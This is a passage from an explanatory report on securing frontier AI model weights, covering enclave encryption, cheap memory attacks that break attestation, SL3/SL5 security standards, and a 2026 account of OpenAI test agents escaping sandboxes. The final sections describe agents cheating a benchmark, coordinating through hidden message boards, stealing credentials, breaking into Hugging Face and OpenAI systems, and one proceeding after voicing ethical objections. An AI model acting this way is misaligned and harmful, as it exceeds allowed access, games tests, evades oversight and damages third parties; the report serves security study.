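Encryption protects weights on disk and on the network, but a server must decrypt them when it loads the model, because its chips need the real values to process a prompt. Anyone who controls the server then, such as an intruder with administrator rights or an employee of the cloud company that owns it, may be able to read the weights from memory.

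Homomorphic encryption would in principle close this gap, because it lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. But it is not yet practical at the scale and speed AI models need, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs. Developers are turning instead to confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator can't look into.

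Engineers often call a TEE a "secure enclave". A TEE protects programs on a single machine, whereas the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft are isolated networks, and data enclaves are places where approved outsiders analyse confidential records.

### From a locked file to an encrypted answer

The processor blocks all other software on the machine, including the core of the operating system, from accessing a TEE's memory. It also disables the debugging tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and NVIDIA has offered similar protection on its AI chips since the H100.

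Running a closed model this way takes seven steps.

1. **Locking the file.** The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key management service. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. **Hardware identity.** The processor holds a secret key that lets it sign statements. The manufacturer vouches for that key, so others can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.
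3. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the start-up software, the operating system and the program that will run the model. If anyone alters the software, the fingerprint changes.
4. **Attestation.** The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It puts the public key and the measurements into a document, which the hardware signs.
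5. **Release of the key.** The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. If everything matches, it sends the data key in a form that only the TEE's private key can open.
6. **Decryption.** The TEE decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip to the AI chip, and the chip decrypts them in a protected part of its own memory.
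7. **Encrypted reply.** The user's software checks the attestation too, then encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Because the key service relies on the signed document, it doesn't have to trust whoever started the machine.

AI chips without these features can still sit behind a TEE on the main processor, but the weights then travel to them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight".

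The encrypted reply is optional. A service can decrypt prompts when they arrive and pass them on to the TEE. This protects the weights, but users must trust the provider with their data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute use the same mechanism mainly to protect users' data. Google's system runs models such as Gemini in enclaves on Google's own AI chips (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*).

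If only the TEE can read users' prompts, the developer's staff can't search them for signs of misuse such as distillation or weapons research, so any such checks have to run inside the TEE.

### Whom each party still has to trust

Everyone in this arrangement depends on the hardware makers. Someone who steals the keys used to certify genuine chips can sign false statements about any machine. A design flaw, or tampering before the chip reaches the data centre, can also defeat the protection.

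Everyone also depends on the program inside the TEE, which handles the unencrypted weights and prompts. The developer worries that it might leak the weights, and the user worries that it might keep the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all parties read its source code, which should contain no secrets. But whoever builds the program from that source code could add something to it. The most thorough remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party builds the program separately and checks that the results are identical.

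The key service is an easier target than the TEE if the developer sets it up badly. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change the rule that reserves the key for approved TEEs. The attacker could then decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. The provider could in principle do the same.

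A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines, although building a secure one is hard. It can also run the service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 as requiring the service to run inside the TEE, which is awkward on some current systems because their TEEs have no permanent storage.

The developer also has to keep the rules for releasing keys up to date. If an approved version of the program turns out to have a flaw and the developer forgets to withdraw its approval, an attacker could start that version, which would still receive the key, and use the flaw to reach the weights. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights.

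None of this protects copies of the weights kept elsewhere. A thief can still use an unencrypted backup from training, or may store encrypted weights in the hope of getting the key or breaking the encryption later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of the most dangerous models could train them inside a TEE from the start, so that even their own staff never hold a readable copy.

### A closed model on the customer's premises

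Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, sometimes because data rules prevent them from sending records elsewhere. A developer that agrees has traditionally had to hand over the weights and rely on a contract. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference design for such installations, describes how to divide control so that the customer can use the model but not read its weights.

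| Party | What it controls | What it gets no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The encrypted weights, the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Customer | Who may use the model, which data goes in and what the logs keep | Readable weights and their keys |
| Operator of the machines | Hardware, network, storage and maintenance | Readable weights, their keys and the contents of working memory |
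| Key-release authority | The list of approved measurements and the release of keys | Administration of the machines, by default |

Mistral's early customer held weights that an employee could post online. Under a design like this one, the customer would hold an encrypted file and a machine that can decrypt it, so if an employee posted the file, the public couldn't run it.

The design is meant to stop people with high-level access to the machines, storage or network from reading the weights through their normal tools. It doesn't stop them from switching the machine off. NVIDIA says the design also doesn't cover malicious software from the model provider, flaws in the program that runs the model, a corrupt administrator of the key service, side channels or physical attack.

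Omitting physical attack is more serious on the customer's premises than in the cloud. A cloud company guards its data centres and would lose customers if its staff tampered with servers. The customer, whom the developer doesn't trust, has the server in its own building and can open the case at any time.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, because the customer controls the logs. A company that offers its model through an API can block a suspicious account within minutes. Here, the developer's main remedy is to refuse the key the next time the machine requests it, but it may never learn of misuse that would justify refusing.

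Much of this technology is not yet in ordinary use. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar system that the software company is exploring with a project called Tinfoil. The system packs encrypted weights in a standard software container and decrypts them only after both the model's provider and the user have checked the TEE. Red Hat does not promise a supported product.

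Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential inference for Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same for Amazon's. Gekker and colleagues nonetheless describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Different chips don't share an attestation format, and most of the work covers finished models rather than training. Security staff also need a way to investigate incidents on machines whose contents they can't inspect, so a TEE can hamper the monitoring that the rest of a gated environment relies on.

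### Three cheap attacks on server memory

In late 2025, three attacks showed that excluding physical attacks leaves a large gap in protection. In each, researchers with physical access to a server attached a small device to its memory.

| Attack | Research team | What it broke | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP protections; on Intel machines, the team could read and change protected memory | Under €50 |
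| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel's SGX, including the keys that sign its attestations | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Mainly Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on newer servers; the team also passed NVIDIA's attestation check without protection | Under $1,000 |

The cost figures come from KU Leuven, Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) and the TEE.fail team. Earlier research had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could assemble their version from second-hand parts. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also take control of the operating system's kernel, but the owner of a server can usually do that.

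Stealing an attestation key is worse than stealing one server's secrets, because an attacker with the key can make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine TEE. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any attestation they liked.

They also used this to get around NVIDIA's protection. After breaking Intel's attestation, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. AI workloads then ran without any TEE but still passed the checks.

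If a developer's key service relied on such checks alone, it would send the key for the weights to the thief's machine. The team demonstrated its attacks on cryptocurrency services, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for language models, not on a developer's closed weights. But the weakness is in the attestation, and services that protect weights use the same kind.

TEEs had also failed without physical tampering. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a software attack that defeated one of AMD's protections in 2023 and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights through a side channel in 2024. Manufacturers can sometimes fix such flaws with an update, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. The team expects physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

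### The chipmakers' reply

The manufacturers did not dispute that the attacks work. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for countermeasures, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). For Battering RAM, Intel recommended an extra safeguard on some newer processors, but it did not plan to register either of the first two attacks as a vulnerability.

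The chipmakers have a reasonable case, since they had stated this limit years earlier and a TEE in a guarded building can still keep out a remote intruder or a curious administrator. The limit also reflects a design compromise. An earlier version of Intel's SGX for personal computers encrypted memory more strongly but covered only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up some of that strength to cover up to a terabyte on servers.

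Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs that protect against physical attack. A developer can't meet that requirement with a TEE whose manufacturer excludes such attacks from the protection it promises.

After the TEE.fail team disclosed its findings, several services began to verify that a TEE is in a secure data centre, or to accept only individual processors they know to be in safe places. Intel says that owners can use certificates to prove which machines are theirs. These checks again require some trust in the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. They help a developer that rents machines from a large cloud company, but not one whose model runs on the premises of a customer it distrusts.

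### Making the AI chip protect itself

Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to depend less on the computer around it. They criticise NVIDIA's Blackwell generation in their SL5 draft because its memory isolation and its checks on code both rely on a TEE in the host processor, so an attacker who defeats that TEE can undermine the AI chip's protection too. TEE.fail had already shown a version of this problem with attestation.

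The draft would have the AI chip control its own isolation. Each chip would carry an identity key from the factory and store its other keys where the host can't reach them. Before decrypting weights or prompts, it would block the host's access to the relevant memory, and it would restore that access only after encrypting the results. It would also encrypt its links to other AI chips, detect physical tampering and, where appropriate, erase its secrets in response.

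Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, covers part of this by not requiring users to trust the host processor. Commercial chips are further behind, and new security features take years to develop, so the draft urges developers to negotiate with manufacturers before a chip's basic design is settled. The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 but isn't sure that suitable chips will exist by then.

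Even a well-isolated chip could leak weights if a compromised host can choose the order of its operations. Suppose the chip accepts only approved operations, including one that copies numbers from one part of its memory to another and one that sends a finished answer to the host. Both are harmless in normal use, but the host could have the chip copy weights to the place where answers go and then ask for the answer. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

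In Ascend-CC, the chip's built-in software checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a developer can merge many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify in advance that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip's manufacturer, so a developer could start sooner, but it makes the software more complex. It may suit a finished model, which repeats the same calculations for every answer, better than research, where people keep changing the calculations. The task force lists as an open question whether each approach is feasible for training models, serving them or studying their internal workings.

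### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would replace the general-purpose server with a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations on them. Gekker and colleagues compare it to the hardware security modules that hold cryptographic keys and use them on request without releasing them. Their experts ranked it eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing.

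The device would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands, only the fixed operations needed to produce answers. It would keep the weights in a section of memory that can be written only once, separate from the section for prompts and results. Fixed connections would prevent the weights from moving into the second section. A separate monitor would look for invalid operations, and the casing would detect intrusion and erase the contents. Because the device would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

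A complete module is probably several years from production. It needs the equivalent of a full AI chip, while existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple electronics. The current American standard for tamper resistance was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind, and leading firms estimate that developing resistance to them would take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues also want to keep the performance loss below about 10%.

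Even a perfectly sealed module could leak information through its normal output. Customers could use its answers to distill the model, and repeated queries might reveal some of the weights, as they did for Carlini and colleagues. Cryptographers have spent decades working out which operations a key-holding device can safely offer, but no comparable research exists for AI models.

### Models that don't work without a key

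Another line of research changes the model itself, so that a stolen copy is useless even outside the protected hardware. AdaLoc, a method developed by Wang and colleagues, uses the fact that a small share of a network's weights has most of the influence on its answers. It sets those weights to zero in the main file and keeps their original values as a key, which restores the model when they are put back.

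Developers keep updating their models, and with earlier methods this further training could undo the lock and leave a model that worked without the key. AdaLoc limits all later training to the weights in the key, so the rest of the file never changes. The owner can update the model by sending out a new key instead of the whole file.

The team tested this on six image and language models. On CIFAR-100, an image test with 100 categories, the updated model scored 1.02% without its key, about the same as guessing. Models locked with earlier methods still scored up to 87.01%. With the key, AdaLoc's models did about as well as models with every weight retrained.

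An encrypted file is also useless without its key, and the reasons are better understood. A keyed model has the advantage that most of its weights could leak in readable form and still be of little value. The key still needs a safe place, and Wang and colleagues assume that a TEE or similar system provides one. Someone who breaks that system with a device like those of 2025 would get the key and the working model.

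The method is also far from ready for the largest models. The test models, such as BERT and ResNet-152, are tiny by current standards and mostly classify images or text. A thief needs only a working model, not the exact missing weights, which Wang and colleagues argue are computationally infeasible to reconstruct. They cite an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network would take millions of years on a supercomputer. Brown and colleagues needed only brief retraining to repair a heavily compressed language model, so a well-funded thief might be able to train replacements for the missing weights too. Wang and colleagues assume that the thief has limited suitable data, but a state or a rival AI company could have plenty.

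## 2026: written standards against criminals and states

RAND's 2024 study described what each security level should achieve, but RAND warned that the study's lists of measures were not a standard. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies and government specialists, published a first draft of controls for SL5. RAND followed in August with a list of controls for SL3. Neither document covers SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary state operations. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry once models reach certain capabilities.

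### Filling in NIST's blanks

Both standards adapt SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thiergart and colleagues chose it for the SL5 draft because high-security organisations already use it and can see at once what they would have to change.

NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls for each organisation to fill in. One control, for example, calls for diverse technologies in certain components without naming the components. The SL5 draft fills in that blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and requires at least two of them, from different manufacturers, on every link. Four other entries in the draft also adapt general controls to counter particular attacks.

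| NIST control | What the SL5 draft requires | Attack it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation | Two people approve sensitive operations on protected weights, and one must be a specially vetted custodian | A corrupt employee, or a thief with one stolen account |
| Authorised software only | No program runs next to the weights until someone has tested and signed it | An intruder's program that copies weights from memory |
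| Access control vestibules | Every entrance to a secure area has two interlocking doors | A stranger who follows an employee inside |
| Component authenticity | The company buys from approved bidders and manufacturers | Counterfeit parts |

A RAND guide to securing AI systems pairs controls with threats in the same way. It lists encrypting the weights and restricting who can read them as controls against model theft. It also lists permissions tied to a person's role as a control against a common software flaw that lets ordinary users call functions meant for administrators.

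### SL3 in a year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercriminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, compared with the 38 routes in its 2024 catalogue. As written, SL3 is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3, which excludes insiders who have access to the weights or can request it.

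RAND designed the list so that a company could implement it in steps within six to 12 months. A company starting from nothing would need to add between five and ten controls a week, though one with a certified security programme should already have many of them. Nobody has yet published an account of a company trying to meet this goal.

In 2024 RAND thought companies could carry out most of its eight urgent priorities within about a year, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* still put the leading companies at only about SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. Companies may have little reason to hurry, even if they could reach SL3 quickly.

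The SL5 draft has only 43 controls, although it is designed against a far stronger attacker. Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting new features into chips. They expect the complete standard to include most controls from existing high-security rules, including the US Department of Defense's rules for cloud systems that hold classified information.

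### The attacker that the SL5 draft assumes

SL5 is meant to protect against the strongest class of attacker RAND defines, a state operation with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Such an operation can also use access its government built up over decades, so some of the developer's suppliers may be compromised before the operation starts.

Besides weights, the draft protects research and software that would help a rival build similar models, the data that goes into a model, and the answers that come out. An attacker could poison the data or use the answers for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent sabotage, since a state that can't copy a rival's model may try to damage it instead.

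The task force expects the defences against states to also address much of the insider threat from misbehaving models, but the first version contains no measures designed specifically for that threat.

### One network, several buildings

The draft's air-gapped network can still connect distant sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, through encrypted links. Only the weight enclaves inside it must each stay within a single building.

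Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row. A spy who has found a flaw in one manufacturer's device would still find the data encrypted by the other. However, the link works only when both devices do, so if each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is available about 99.8% of the time. The devices are supposed to cut the connection when they fail, and the task force has not yet decided how to provide backups.

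When traffic from an enclave leaves the secure area, it must travel through hardened conduits with alarms, even if it is encrypted. American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Those rules, known as ICD 705, are the model for the buildings. Every computer that can reach protected information over the network must be in a "Red Zone", an area whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The zone is soundproofed and has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment stops outsiders from inferring what the machines are doing from the electricity they draw. If an alarm goes off, someone must respond within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away.

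Servers that handle protected weights also need shielded racks. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which reduces a signal's power ten-billionfold. Thiergart and colleagues say such strong shielding is needed because states can extract secrets from electromagnetic emissions, and because an advanced model might deliberately vary those emissions to communicate with someone outside. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973. The task force hasn't decided whether every rack needs the full specification, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

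The task force also hasn't settled who should judge whether a building passes. In the current draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager certifies it. The task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The certifier would work for a company that might have to delay its most important project if the building failed.

### What comes through the loading door

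An air-gapped network still needs chips and data from outside, and either can carry an attack inside. For hardware, the draft calls for an inventory of suppliers, continuous checks on them, and contracts that bind subcontractors to the same duties. Staff should inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. The company should use more than one supplier where the market has several.

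Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the company tests a sample. It checks that the server can't read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Testing a sample works well for finding a design fault that affects every chip, but less well for finding selective tampering. If a spy altered one chip in 1,000, a sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including an altered one. Even then, the test might miss the change, because someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses its other protections.

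Incoming data could be poisoned in ways that affect a model only later. For example, pages added to its training data might teach it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A company following the draft would receive all outside data in a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Software would then screen text, images, sound, video and code and quarantine anything suspicious. People would review all or a sample of the quarantined data. The company would also record which version of the software had screened each item, so that it could recheck old data after improving the software.

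Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best existing defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require the screening anyway, along with investment in research, but are not sure the necessary breakthroughs will come. A state that can't breach the network boundary might therefore still influence the models inside it by publishing material it expects the developer to collect.

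### An experiment behind the SL5 gate

Suppose the researcher from the first section wants to try her new training method on a protected model in such a facility. She can't work from home, because every point of access to the network is inside a Red Zone. She leaves her phone outside. There is no camera or microphone at her desk, so she can't video-call a colleague about a problem.

The draft allows people to enter a Red Zone unescorted only if they hold the highest of its five vetting levels, which is for custodians of the weights. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times. Read literally, this means a developer would have to either vet large numbers of ordinary researchers as custodians or pay custodians to accompany them while they work there.

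Her method uses a public software library and a new dataset. Today she might download both in a few minutes, or ask for an exception if the network blocked them. Here they go through the staging area, and if the screening software flags the dataset, she has to wait for a reviewer. Once they are inside, she can work fairly normally. The network outside the enclaves permits code without a full human review if it runs in a confined environment with limited privileges, so she can test her method there on a less sensitive model and correct mistakes as she goes.

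She loses the most time when she moves to the protected model. Her code has to pass testing designed with state attackers in mind, and someone has to sign it before it can enter the enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so she can't pause the experiment, look at some of the weights and change a line. If testing and signing together took a day, ten corrections would take two working weeks.

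Research on the model's internals changes in the same way. A researcher normally follows up whatever looks odd, but here she has to decide in advance what the program should measure, and the results must fit under the cap on outgoing data. If the experiment succeeds and a team in another building wants the retrained model, two people have to authorise the transfer and someone carries it there on an encrypted drive.

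The design suits an automated researcher better. The protected model can stay in the enclave and send out code for experiments, which run in the confined environments outside. How well this works depends on the strength of those environments. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reports that agents escaped from virtual machines, a common way of confining code, after OpenAI told them to look for weaknesses. In the SL5 design, code that escaped in a similar way would still be outside the enclave, but it could expose research methods stored elsewhere on the network.

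### The case for starting now

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They do not ask developers to work this way today. As with chips, a developer has to plan buildings early, because it can't add shielding to a finished data centre on short notice. If it waits until a model clearly needs this protection, it may be too late to start building.

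Their schedule is tight. Nevo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the missing technology would take five years, so it would be ready in 2029 only if serious work began immediately. The task force was founded in March 2025 and published its first draft a year later.

Keeping the option open also costs money, and the draft contains no estimate of how much. Some spending, such as on better inspection of parts, would be useful at any security level, but other spending is risky until the requirements are settled. A company that shields every rack to the full specification could later find that a cheaper specification would have been enough, while a company that waits for the final version might not be ready in time. The most defensible purchases for now are probably those that are slow to arrive and unlikely to change, above all the security features in future chips.

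### Can anyone keep a working file from a top state?

The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation have a strong argument. Weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and people have to maintain the machines that read them. A state needs only one way in and can keep trying for years. Gekker and colleagues favour an ambitious research programme but still call protecting weights from such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

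The task force's defences are meant to fail separately, like the independent layers in RAND's study. An attacker who takes over the enclave's software is still limited by the cap on outgoing data, and a bribed engineer can't approve a transfer alone. This makes theft harder, but a state might still manage it, and nobody can test the design against a real billion-dollar operation.

The difficulty also depends on what the model is used for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts that communicate under mathematically verified rules, and it uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers can plan such a building around one task that changes little. Research is harder to protect because people constantly alter the code, bring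 in data and examine the weights. Protection that can withstand state attackers may therefore become practical for a finished model well before it does for the laboratory that made it.

### Is it worth the trouble?

In an October 2026 interview with Fortune, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler raised a practical objection to cutting AI data centres off from the internet. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that he said this would practically require research teams to move into the centres, in Iowa or wherever else they were. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) adds that he questioned whether the security benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

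An anonymous OpenAI security engineer made a related point in September, according to InfoCom. He said that training needs access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments involved. A rule that looks simple from outside could therefore interrupt many people every day.

The SL5 draft partly solves the problem of Iowa. Its air gap surrounds the whole network, including offices in other cities, so researchers could stay in San Francisco if the company built a Red Zone there. But the task force's doubts about long-distance links between enclaves would also apply to links with offices. The cap would still slow the theft of weights over such a link, but not the theft of methods that researchers discuss and write down.

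Adler's point about acting alone is harder to answer. If two companies have similar models and only one builds an SL5 facility, a state can steal from the other. The careful company has then paid for the buildings and slowed its research, while its rival gains time and the state gets a comparable model anyway. A company with a clear lead benefits more from such a facility, because there is no equally good model to steal elsewhere. The objection therefore supports requiring similar protection from all leading developers at least as much as it supports giving up on air gaps.

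That would probably involve governments. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that the cost of SL5 gives companies poor incentives and that public help is probably necessary, but warns that government involvement has its own risks. A private company working alone already cannot obtain some of the strongest measures mentioned in the SL5 draft, such as encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency for government use and a programme of trusted chip factories. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether private background checks can ever be good enough.

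The dispute would be much easier to settle if developers knew how much an isolated network slows research and how much it lowers the chance of theft. Anthropic has begun to measure the slowdown with its prototype. The effect on theft is much harder to measure, because a developer may never learn of a successful theft and can't count the attacks that a state decided not to attempt.

### Interest without adoption

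Senior security staff at the leading companies have taken part in the work on SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, among others, but add that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the document. The draft names no company or government that has adopted it, nor does RAND's summary of the SL3 list.

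OpenAI came closer to isolation in October 2026, after one of its models had got onto the internet during training. On the 23rd it announced that it had removed live internet access from all training of its most advanced models, which now learn to browse on a stored copy of the web. This barrier is much weaker than the SL5 air gap. Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still run their experiments remotely. That avoids Adler's problem, but a thief who took over a researcher's account might still have a way in.

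The rules in the EU, California and New York leave companies room to choose their own controls. When RAND looked for ways to strengthen security at AI companies, it studied the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where compliance regimes enforce security standards. AI developers can still decide whether to follow either of the new standards.

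## May to November 2026: models that got out of their test environments

OpenAI reported two incidents in 2026 in which its models got out of the environments meant to contain them. In July, models under test broke into Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In September, another model reached the internet from a training run through a misconfigured service. Both times, the models were working on tasks OpenAI had given them and got out through a service that the environment used for ordinary work, without needing a thief or a dishonest employee.

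### The sandbox and its package service

OpenAI ran each test in a sandbox, which was an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The model worked as an agent, meaning it used tools such as a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Many agents ran at once, each in its own sandbox. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, and agents in different sandboxes were not supposed to communicate.

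Programming tasks often need extra software packages, which usually come from public websites. OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, so that the sandboxes didn't have to contact those sites. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), many sandboxes shared a single Artifactory login.

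The July tests used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To find the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that customers' versions have and let some agents work for far longer than customers' agents can. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

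### From a note to a break-in

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The shared login let agents write files as well as fetch packages, so this took no hacking. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory.

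Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, blocked the flaws it had found and started a rebuilt version, which wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. They also started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and by Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed upload limits two years earlier. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

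The agents were looking for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtain some internal data and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator rights across several clusters in under 13 hours.

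The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer by cheating, but they had read the public version of the test's code, which also checks how a model found its answer. They continued the break-in partly to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the board. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on a model's objections to keep it inside the sandbox.

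### OpenAI's cluster and the weights

From 13 July, agents again attacked OpenAI's network. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual computers. In a separate test that day, another unreleased model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model used this material to create a new administrator credential without repeating the earlier break-in.

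OpenAI's security software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store. These included the security software's own credentials. Shortly before 16:00 the agents had full control of one of the underlying machines. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Stopping them immediately after the alert would have prevented much of what followed.

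Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The companies realised that they had probably been investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

OpenAI did not say in either of its August accounts whether any model weights left the company. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models that did most of the hacking, and locked down their weights. It missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. It also moved the weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

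Replacing keys is a sensible precaution after an intruder has read hundreds of secrets, and doesn't mean that anyone copied the weights. A theft of weights seems unlikely, because the agents were after test answers and the largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a one-terabyte weight file. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets would have opened the storage that held weights, so it's unclear how close a thief with the same access could have come to stealing them.

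### Why nobody joined up the signs

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity several times before they understood it.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | Security software detected a scan of the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
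| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |

In a test where agents are instructed to hack, an alert about hacking is easy to mistake for normal activity. The people who saw the agents communicating in May and those who repaired Artifactory in July also had different parts of the evidence. The July team treated the takeover as a set of software flaws and fixed them, but still left agents that were being tested on hacking connected to a service that could reach the internet. The agents got out again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

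OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. Staff also have to act on an alert, and in June they received one but let the test continue.

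OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who may stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### One hole in every sandbox

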